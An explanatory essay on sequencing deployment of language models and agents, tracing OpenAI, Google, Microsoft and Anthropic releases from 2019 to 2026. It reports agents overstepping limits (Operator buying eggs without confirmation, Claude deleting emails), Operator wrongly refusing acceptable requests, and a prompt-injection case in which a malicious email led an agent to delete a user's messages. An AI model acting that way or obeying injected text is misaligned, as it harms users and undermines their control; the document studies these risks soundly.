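# Sequencing deployment of language models from narrow tasks to open-ended ones

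## Narrow tasks, open-ended tasks and the stages between them

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. One model can translate a contract, sort complaints into categories, write software or hold a conversation, without a separate system for each job. When OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, first sold access to its models in 2020, it described a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface and contrasted it with AI systems that have a single use. Unlike a payroll program, which only computes pay, a language model will attempt almost anything a user types, well or badly, so someone has to decide which tasks to give it first, which to add later, and what would justify each addition.

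Sequencing deployment means taking that decision in stages. A stage is a period in which a system has a fixed set of tasks, users, permissions and human checks. A gate is the evidence required before the system moves to the next stage. Government guidance now recommends a similar approach for agents, which are language models that use tools (a web browser, a database, a payment system) and take several steps towards a goal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases and to roll both back after failures. The purpose is to limit risk until operators and users understand what the agent cannot do.

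The phrase "staged release" earlier referred to publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone who downloaded those versions could use them for any task. Sequenced deployment can instead keep the same model throughout and change only which tasks it is allowed to do. This requires the developer to keep control of access so that it can end a stage that goes badly.

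### Bounded and open-ended tasks

A task is bounded when someone can state its inputs, permitted outputs and test of success in advance. Sorting support tickets into a dozen queues and checking a document against a list of rules are both bounded tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, recommends starting with routine work of this kind, because it has stable formats and explicit success criteria, and deploying agents last.

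A task is open-ended when nobody can list its inputs, its steps or its test of success in advance. Any one of these gaps is enough, and the task "Find out why sales fell and do something about it" has all three. The Australian Signals Directorate counts the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from ordinary language-model systems.

The line between narrow and open-ended tasks is blurrier than these definitions suggest. People phrase the same request in countless ways, so no task that accepts ordinary language has a complete list of exact inputs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of one customer writing "cancel my subscription" and another writing "end my plan". They found that models differ a good deal in how much such rewording affects their performance. Developers can list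 the kinds of request they expect, but they then have to test different wordings of each.

The boundary between narrow and open-ended tasks also depends on how the developer defines the task. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) observes that one question and one answer may be the natural unit for a simple classification service, while settling a billing dispute can take several exchanges. Someone has to decide when the dispute is over and whether passing the customer to a human counts as a success or a failure. These decisions can turn part of an open-ended job into a bounded task.

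OpenAI's 2020 rules used "open-ended" in a related sense, for applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts. OpenAI was worried about misuse by users, while the definitions above concern the system's own errors, which can occur even when users are honest.

### Who checks the output, and what an error costs

Assistive use differs from autonomous use in that a person checks the output before it takes effect. According to Rabanser and colleagues, programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews each suggestion. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

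The failure rate is the share of cases in which the system does not do what was required. The catch rate is the share of its errors that a human reviewer notices and stops. Assistive use guarantees that a reviewer looks at the output, but the catch rate may still be low.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and notes that the car industry's levels of driving automation are now a basis for regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work, while an observer can only monitor it and so learns of an error after it has happened. An agent with an approver asks permission in specified risky situations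 and otherwise proceeds, so on the definitions used here it is in assistive use for some of its actions and autonomous use for the rest.

High-stakes use is use in which a single error can cause serious or irreversible harm, whether or not a person checks the output. The relevant measure is the severity of one failure, including whether anyone can undo it. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No sensible firm would treat them as interchangeable, even though they fail equally often.

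The stakes of a task vary separately from how open-ended it is. Brainstorming product names is open-ended because there is no list of right answers and no fixed way to reach a good one, yet a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. Calculating a drug dose is about as narrow as a task can be, since it means multiplying a patient's weight by a prescribed amount per kilogram, and a pharmacist can verify the result. But a misplaced decimal point can kill the patient. A developer who ranked tasks only by how well defined they are would give a model the dose calculation before the brainstorming.

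### What a developer can widen

A developer can expand a model's deployment in four ways: broader tasks, more users, more permissions or fewer human checks. Published schemes often combine some of these into one scale. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, has five levels. At the first, the agent runs only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. At the second, it can retrieve and summarise approved information. At the third, it can prepare actions that a person must approve. At the fourth, it can execute limited actions within set bounds, and at the fifth, it can run whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. *CAGE-1* advises most enterprises to begin with the levels at which a person executes or approves every action.

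The ladder's underlying order of permissions (read, draft, act) is a sensible default. But the ladder loosens human approval at the same stage as it grants the power to act, and a developer can separate the two. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision, so it has narrow permissions and a great deal of autonomy. Another agent may have many tools but stop to ask for feedback as it works.

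Adding users changes the cases a system meets as well as the scale of its deployment. Reliability, in the engineering sense that Zhao adopts, is the probability of performing as required over future use under stated conditions. Those conditions include the operational profile, which is the mix of cases a system will meet in use, with their frequencies. Two groups can run the same software and experience different failure rates because one group more often sends requests that make it fail. Some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews, serve only their own employees, among whom errors have milder consequences and an expert is close by. Opening such a system to the public may lower its reliability without any change to the software.

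There is some precedent for treating the four separately. Before an outside application could go live on its 2020 service, OpenAI asked separately how open-ended the application was, how risky it was and who its end users were. Later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expanding "autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Widening one at a time also helps the developer find the cause if failures rise after the change.

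### A support assistant in four stages

Consider an invented example, an online retailer that introduces a customer-support assistant.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Permissions | What staff approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts replies to customers' messages | Read accounts and policies, draft | Every reply |
| 2 | Also sends replies to a fixed list of routine questions | Adds sending those replies | All other replies |
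| 3 | Also issues refunds up to a limit | Adds small refunds | Non-routine replies, larger refunds |
| 4 | Handles any request | Full account access | Nothing |

In stage 1 a customer may write about anything, so the drafting task is open-ended from the first day. The stage is narrow because the assistant's permissions are limited and an employee checks its drafts. As long as she notices the error, a nonsensical draft wastes only a few minutes of her time.

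Stage 2 is the reverse, a bounded task in autonomous use. A wrong answer can be expensive even when the assistant handles no money. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and ordered it to pay damages.

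Refunds, in stage 3, introduce a different kind of problem. In another of the same paper's examples, an agent might approve the same request on three attempts out of five and refuse it on the other two, and would then treat customers in identical circumstances differently. The retailer's limit caps the loss on any one refund, but not the total loss if the assistant makes the same mistake for thousands of people.

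Stage 4 widens almost everything at once, so a cautious firm would split it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a support agent receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component connected to the agent, exploits permissions that the system checked only once, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack can succeed even if the agent never misunderstands a customer, so a record of good answers from stages 1 to 3 would not have revealed the risk.

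Each move between stages needs its own gate, and the number of test cases needed to pass a gate grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls.

### The argument for starting narrow, and the doubt

The argument for starting with narrow tasks is that errors made under tight limits do less damage. They are also easier to recognise, because the developer has said beforehand what a correct output looks like. The developer can then use what it learns from them to change the system, the limits or the instructions to staff before the next stage exposes more people to harm.

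Errors do less harm mainly because their severity is low, permissions are restricted and humans check the work. Boundedness reduces the harm only a little, as the dose calculation shows, but it makes errors recognisable. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to begin with "clearly defined low risk tasks", and both conditions are needed. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes agents that come close to meeting both. They write bug reports for engineers to review and cannot modify the live system.

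OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the fullest early testimony for the claim about learning. The company had feared that people would use GPT-3 (2020) to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of outputs. A pilot of long-form writing then indicated that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. The pilot corrected a mistaken belief, which fits the argument, but the episode also shows that a developer can restrict the wrong thing. OpenAI also reports kinds of misuse that it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products. It learned of them from real use, and a sufficiently narrow first stage might have hidden them. Because this is a company's account of its own conduct, with no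 comparison group, it can illustrate the argument but not settle it.

The main doubt is whether success on a narrow task predicts success on a wider one. A model's scores can differ sharply even between tasks that look alike. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, not measured in real use, but a retailer that knew only the higher score would have had a poor guide to the model's performance on the other set.

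*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on AI in software engineering, points out that a high success rate on single steps can still result in a low success rate on a long task if each step depends on the one before. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found moderate gains in reliability on simulated customer service, but barely any on a more open-ended set of assistant tasks. They suggest the structure of the customer-service tasks as one explanation, but say the difficulty of the tests or the evaluation method may also have contributed.

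Early errors still do little harm, but the doubt about whether performance at one stage predicts performance at the next suggests that a gate should rest on cases from the stage ahead. The retailer could have its assistant propose refunds for some months while staff decide every one, and compare the two sets of decisions before the assistant issues any money. *From Determinism to Delegation* calls this kind of arrangement shadow mode. It suits refunds because the retailer can describe what a refund request looks like and what the right decision would have been. The retailer has no such description for stage 4, which permits "any request".

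## How text models were released, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI's first staged release, of GPT-2, went from the smallest version to the largest. The version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) came out in February 2019, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company explained that it had held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text, the 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI counted the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the largest. It had also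 found no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

Staged releases acted as a kind of gate, but a developer cannot always hold back the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service in 2022. The model itself leaked 12 days later.

### The review of GPT-3 applications

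In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access through an API, which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI said it could not easily predict what people would build, so it felt safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model whose access it could not adjust. It started with users it had vetted individually. A copy of the announcement from the end of July mentions this vetting and a threat to cut off harmful uses, but no review of the applications users built. By 18 September OpenAI had added a description of a mandatory "production review", so its public restrictions on users came before those on tasks.

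OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky an application was, who would use it, whether the company currently supported that use, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also listed constraints that could make an application safer. A developer could keep a human in the loop, restrict who used the application, limit its topics, cap the length of inputs or outputs, filter the content, process the output before showing it, or monitor use.

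A topic limit narrows the task, while a human reviewer or a restricted set of users leaves it as open-ended as before. With a length cap, users can still ask for anything, but only in small amounts.

Developers could experiment before OpenAI reviewed their applications. Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 programming book, explains that OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people received its output, even if they were all colleagues of the developer. Developers who launched to more people than that without approval could lose access to the API. The easiest applications to approve performed bounded tasks. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, from the same book, describes one that answered questions only from a file of answers the developer had supplied. OpenAI's guidelines classed it as "almost-always approvable", though the company still decided case by case.

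The guidelines limited writing tools to 30 tokens (pieces of words), or about two sentences, for text on a topic of the user's choosing, according to developers who quoted them in *Content Completer requirements library*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. They did not allow tools that wrote a whole paragraph on request.

Open-ended chatbots faced the highest bar. According to guidelines quoted in *Safety guidance*, another forum thread, OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they had "extremely strong controls on limited topics/response-types", but refused romantic and sexual chatbots altogether. General friendship bots with open-ended topics had to meet what the guidelines called a very high bar. One reply in the thread, apparently from OpenAI staff, called open-ended chatbots a disallowed use. After a developer pointed out that the written rules did not quite forbid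 them, a later reply again referred to a high bar. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because one of OpenAI's examples of meeting the bar was reliably confining conversation to a few named topics, which would have meant the chatbot was no longer open-ended.

The general criteria of 2020 had emphasised misuse, but the chatbot rules also covered the system's own mistakes. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes the company's list of risks, which includes wrongly answering someone who asks whether they are having a medical emergency. A developer in the same thread objected that the rules ignored context, since a character in a computer game could say false things without misleading anyone. The objection has some force, because a ban on a type of application covers harmless instances as well as dangerous ones. Another developer had built a general-knowledge chatbot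 and found its travel advice on Hawaii very good, but the same chatbot said that certain racial slurs were not racist. The developer could not have predicted this from the travel answers. However, OpenAI's content filter had been left off, so the result may not be representative of a properly protected system.

OpenAI did not apply the rules evenly. Developers in the thread on writing tools complained that an established company was generating whole paragraphs when newcomers could not. OpenAI replied publicly that it sometimes made exceptions, for instance for applications approved under earlier rules or for selected partners. Approval for those firms therefore depended partly on when they had applied or on their relationship with OpenAI, neither of which is evidence of reliability.

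By March 2021 more than 300 applications had passed the review and together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). One summarised customer feedback for businesses, and another improved search on news sites. A third let a fictional character called Lucy hold natural conversations, so the review allowed at least some fairly open-ended dialogue. OpenAI required safety measures before launch, such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human review. It did not publish any application's failure rate or a maximum rate for approval.

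### What the length limits measured

OpenAI later tested one of these limits, the cap on output length, in the pilot of long-form writing described earlier, and found that it had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI could not directly measure how likely an application was to spread disinformation, so it had limited length, which was easy to measure, on the assumption that longer outputs carried more risk.

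They need not go together, because the cap applied to each output separately, and a propaganda campaign can work through thousands of short comments.

OpenAI's rules for summarising tools had a similar mismatch. It sometimes approved these tools with a maximum input of 150 tokens. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user submitted or only to each API request. After some discussion, the developer concluded that an application might be approved if it split a 600-token passage into four requests. On that reading, developers would have had to split longer passages, but the cap would hardly have limited what users could summarise.

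The pilot is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gave no figures and said its work on long-form writing involved a small number of customers. Customers in a closely watched pilot may break the rules less often than others would, whatever the length of their texts. The pilot also measured policy violations, not ordinary mistakes. A length cap could still help with mistakes, because a reviewer can check two sentences more carefully than two pages. The result does not apply to human review or topic limits, which OpenAI did not report testing in this way.

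Even so, a sensible way to test a proxy is to relax a limit for a few users and watch for the harm it was supposed to prevent. Without the pilot, OpenAI might have kept the caps for years, hindering every developer with a legitimate use for long text.

OpenAI had also misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3. It first built its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malicious software. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including roleplaying racist fantasies. It admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. A review that asks developers how they will prevent misuse is limited by how well the reviewers can predict that misuse.

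### How the review ended

OpenAI took the controls apart over about two years.

| Date | Change | Check before an outside application went live |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private beta with vetted users | None described publicly |
| September 2020 | OpenAI describes the production review | Review and approval |
| 18 November 2021 | Waiting list for API access ends | Review and approval |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers need not wait for approval | Submission only |
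| 9 November 2022 | Developers need not register applications | None |

OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards when it removed the waiting list, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. In the same announcement, it banned adult content because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". OpenAI said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some of the banned categories as the system improved. This was close to a gate based on reliability, although it depended on how reliably OpenAI could detect bad content rather than on the reliability of the model's answers.

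By the middle of 2022, approval before launch had become one option among several. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with the model developers Cohere and AI21 Labs, lists it as a possible way to enforce usage rules, alongside rate limits, content filtering and monitoring. The statement also recommends comprehensive evaluation, extra scrutiny in certain domains and public documentation of known weaknesses, but it does not recommend an order in which to release tasks or a level of reliability to reach first. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft commented in support. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* allows customers to serve live users without individual approval, provided they follow the company's terms.

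The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes the October 2022 change as a move to an "outcomes-based approach". From November, the company relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Monitoring has an advantage over advance review because it deals with what people do rather than what they propose to do. However, it finds a harmful output only after someone has received it, which may be tolerable for a bad advertising slogan but much less so for bad medical advice.

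OpenAI kept some restrictions on use. In February 2023 it added more specific rules for industries it considered high-risk. Its policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, medicine and law without human review. The policies no longer list open-endedness as a ground for refusing an application, but they still restrict applications based on how severe the harm could be and whether a human checks the output. These two factors most affect how much harm a single error can do, so the later rules are arguably better targeted than the token limits were. They are also harder to enforce, because OpenAI does not review applications before they reach the public.

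### ChatGPT and the case for learning from use

On 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped registering applications, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public. The chatbot would discuss almost any subject, and OpenAI had set a very high bar for other developers' products of this kind. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described the release as a test phase to help the company improve its systems through user feedback. Unlike the applications OpenAI had turned away, ChatGPT was trained on human ratings to reduce hateful and false statements, and OpenAI ran it directly and could change or withdraw the service.

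The weakness of relying on users to catch errors was visible on ChatGPT's first day. In a demonstration for MIT Technology Review (2022), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman asked it about diffusion models, a technique for generating images. ChatGPT misunderstood him, and later misidentified the technique behind OpenAI's own image generator, DALL-E. It answered correctly on the fourth attempt, after Schulman had typed the relevant fact himself. The magazine pointed out that this kind of correction requires a user who can spot the mistake, so it fails when people ask about things they do not already know. Using ChatGPT counts as assistive use if the reader checks the answer before acting on it, but a reader without the relevant knowledge may catch almost none of the errors.

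A week after the launch, *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy organisation EPIC, warned of significant risks of bias now that anyone could use the system.

OpenAI set out its general defence of releasing systems as they improve ("iterative deployment") in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company argues that AI improves gradually, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that releasing systems this way exposes threats that nobody foresaw in the laboratory and gives society time to adjust. The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 lends some support to the claim about unforeseen threats.

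The argument for iterative deployment assumes that lessons from one system carry over to the next. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of an AI governance institute at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that gradual release may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought OpenAI should test systems properly in isolation before releasing them.

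OpenAI's own account of its measurements lends support to these critics. In March 2022, less than nine months before it released ChatGPT, the company wrote that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice, and that its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". It had built new classifiers and metrics for toxic or prohibited content, but these could not measure how often a general chatbot would give a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

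In OpenAI's favour, nobody can fully measure the reliability of an open-ended system before release, because its operational profile depends on what people decide to ask. Some exposure to real users is therefore unavoidable, but it can start with a limited group. OpenAI had started GPT-3 with a small private group for this reason, and a larger closed trial of ChatGPT could have given at least a rough picture of the requests to expect.

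OpenAI later presented its caution over GPT-2 as excessive, a product of the belief that powerful AI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped decide how to release GPT-2, disputed this. He said that no such belief had been involved, and that GPT-2 had itself been released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step. He feared that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow down. The question of who bears that burden arises before every new stage of deployment. When evidence is missing, a developer that must show the next stage is safe enough has to wait, but it can go ahead if critics must show that the stage is dangerous.

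### Narrow demonstrations at Google, turn limits at Microsoft

Google took a narrower route with LaMDA, a conversational model it had announced in 2021. In August 2022 it began admitting small groups of people in the United States to AI Test Kitchen, an app with three demonstrations. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In another, the user typed a goal and LaMDA listed smaller steps towards it. In the third, LaMDA was supposed to keep the conversation on dogs, even if the user tried to change the subject.

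The dog conversation restricted the topic but let people phrase their messages however they liked. Anyone could see whether the model had left the subject, so Google could learn how well LaMDA kept to a restriction, but much less about what people would ask a chatbot without a topic limit or how accurate its answers would be.

Microsoft, by contrast, tightened the limits on its Bing chatbot after release. It opened the chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, with no tight cap on the length of conversations. Within days users were publishing strange and hostile conversations with it. In one, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It raised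 the limits to six and 60 a few days later, and raised them further after that.

Microsoft's turn limit was a proxy, like OpenAI's token caps, but Microsoft had better grounds for it because it had seen its chatbot go wrong in long conversations. OpenAI had based its caps on a forecast about propaganda. Raising the turn limit in small steps also let Microsoft check whether the problem came back. But users had already encountered the problem by the time Microsoft acted, and the limit doesn't prevent factual errors in the first reply.

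Google started narrow, Microsoft started broad, and OpenAI moved from narrow to broad. Their results can't show which approach was better, because the companies used different models, served different users and did not publish comparable counts of errors or harm. There was also little time to see how well Google's narrow approach worked, because Google released a general chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

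OpenAI improved its models, filters and monitoring in the same years that it relaxed its review, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects. These documents show which criteria a company stated, when it dropped them and what reasons it gave. It remains a matter of judgement whether a slower or narrower sequence would have prevented harm or only delayed useful products.

### Chatbots that answered the public unchecked

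A model's developer can restrict its use, but the organisations that deploy chatbots choose their own tasks and checks. Two well-known chatbot failures involved fairly narrow subjects.

Jake Moffatt, the customer in the Air Canada case, consulted the airline's chatbot in November 2022 after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. This was wrong, though the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have followed the link. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.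 By the time the ruling made the news, the chatbot was no longer on the airline's website.

The Air Canada case is better evidence about responsibility than about language models, because the chatbot may have been an older kind of program. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released. The ruling still matters for sequencing because it suggests that a company cannot make a customer bear the loss from an unchecked answer by publishing the right answer elsewhere.

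In October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams of New York City launched a pilot chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It used a language model and was built on Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, an investigative technology news site, asked it ordinary questions, and it said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city. Adams acknowledged errors but kept the chatbot online, and the city strengthened its warnings to users. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said that he would shut it down to save money.

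These reports do not give a failure rate, because reporters were looking for mistakes and nobody published how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly. Limiting a chatbot to a bounded subject makes it possible to test its answers before launch, but someone still has to do the testing. Here, a few officials could have found these errors by asking the chatbot a list of common questions and checking its answers against the city's own laws.

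The warnings were a poor replacement for that test. In them, the city asked business owners to check the answers, but many owners were presumably using the chatbot because they did not know the law. A city employee who knew the rules would have caught far more of the errors, though replies would have been slower. The city could also have started by having the chatbot draft answers for such an employee, and then let it reply directly only on the kinds of questions where its drafts had been consistently right.

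## How agents were released, 2024 to 2026

The New York and Air Canada chatbots could do harm only if someone acted on their answers. From October 2024, developers released general-purpose agents that act directly, by clicking buttons, filling in forms and running commands on a computer. OpenAI had once refused applications for being too open-ended, but it and its rivals let these agents attempt almost any task from the first day. Instead, they limited which websites an agent could open and which data it could reach, and required a user's approval for some actions. They still restricted some tasks, mostly those where one error or one malicious user could do serious harm.

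| Product and launch | First users | Refused or blocked | User's approval needed for | Failure rates at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Any developer, in public beta | Nothing in the announcement | Nothing in the announcement | Failed 85% of test tasks |
| Operator, January 2025 | A small group | Bank transactions, share trading, high-stakes decisions | Purchases, emails, deletions | 13 errors in 100 prompts |
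| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Bank transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Purchases and other consequential actions | Missed 9% of required confirmations |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Financial and pirated-content sites | Purchases, publishing | 11.2% of attacks succeeded |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates are history.

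### Any task, but not any action

The first of the four releases had the loosest conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered developers a model that looked at a screen, moved the cursor and typed. Anthropic called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks, but nothing in the announcement enforced this advice. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the model completed 14.9% of tasks when it worked from screenshots, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. Its weakness acted as a partial restriction, because few developers would have left such a system unsupervised.

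That protection fades as models improve, because users have less reason to watch an agent that usually succeeds. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. That score is not directly comparable with scores on the earlier version of the test.

Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, had tighter limits. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) separates a user's task, such as buying a pair of shoes, from the actions it involves, such as searching, opening the checkout page and paying. It sorts both by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be undone. Operator could search for shoes freely but had to ask before paying. OpenAI trained it to refuse a few tasks, including share trading. On email sites and others where mistakes could be serious, a feature called watch mode paused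 the agent whenever the user stopped watching.

Sorting actions suits open-ended work better than the review of GPT-3 applications did. Nobody can list every task people will give a browser agent, but a fairly short list covers the actions that spend money, send messages or delete data. Most other steps are easy to reverse. The approach is weaker where harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful result, a problem OpenAI encountered in 2026.

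To measure ordinary mistakes, OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. The disclosure is unusually useful because OpenAI counted errors by severity on tasks meant to approximate real use. However, the choice of tasks was still a guess, and OpenAI expected users to bring new tasks and new kinds of error.

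The caution had a price. On OpenAI's standard test, Operator handled only 55% of acceptable requests without wrongly refusing, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

### What a confirmation can stop

OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to reduce the harm from Operator's mistakes. In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation.

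A confirmation stops an error only if the agent asks for it and the user then notices that something is wrong. OpenAI found that Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a user who notices every error put in front of them would catch 92% of errors, and one who notices half would catch 46%. If all five of Operator's serious errors were of a kind that required approval, the first user would suffer a serious error in about one in 250 tasks and the second in about one in 37. OpenAI's system card doesn't report how often users notice errors when asked to confirm.

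An agent can also fail to ask before it acts. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without checking with him. OpenAI had instructed the model to get a final confirmation before submitting a purchase, according to *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025). This safeguard was fragile because the same model that might make the mistake also decided whether to ask. A payment page that required the user's own click would not depend on the model's judgement.

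Operator's purchase of eggs for Fowler without asking him shows that the failure could happen to an ordinary user on a routine errand, but, like the errors of New York's chatbot, it doesn't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI reported that a later version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, and in every financial transaction in the test set. Unapproved purchases were the right failure to fix first, though a perfect score on a test set does not rule out rare failures in use.

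### ChatGPT agent reached more people with more tools

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI expanded the tools and the audience at the same time. It offered the agent first to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, and planned to add business and education customers within weeks (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Pro users received 400 messages a month and other paying users 40. OpenAI acknowledged that the broader reach and extra tools made the overall risk higher than Operator's, despite new safeguards.

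OpenAI withheld some permissions from ChatGPT agent at launch. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which an attacker might have tried to steal. Its terminal could download images and certain datasets but had little other access to the internet. Watch mode remained in place on sensitive sites. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these limits, and that for watch mode it would consider other safeguards and what it learned from use. It did not specify what failure rate would justify a change, so outsiders could not tell how close the agent was to qualifying.

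Some test scores fell before the audience grew. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 92.1% for the newer version of Operator, although OpenAI said flaws in the test made the agent's figure too low. The agent asked before every financial transaction in the test set, but it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the newer Operator.

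Results on prompt injection were also mixed. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of browser tests, up from 89% for the newer version of Operator. When attackers tried to make it fetch and hand over private data, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. These tests left out the monitors and filters OpenAI had added, which may have stopped many of the remaining attacks. Still, a firm that refused to expand an agent's abilities if any important measure had worsened would have had to delay this release.

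### From the user's approval to automatic approval

Anthropic first released its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to a smaller group of 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that users could limit which sites the agent visited and had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases, and that Anthropic blocked financial services and some other categories of site.

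Anthropic tested the agent with 123 prompt injections covering 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% succeeded. In one successful attack, a malicious email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

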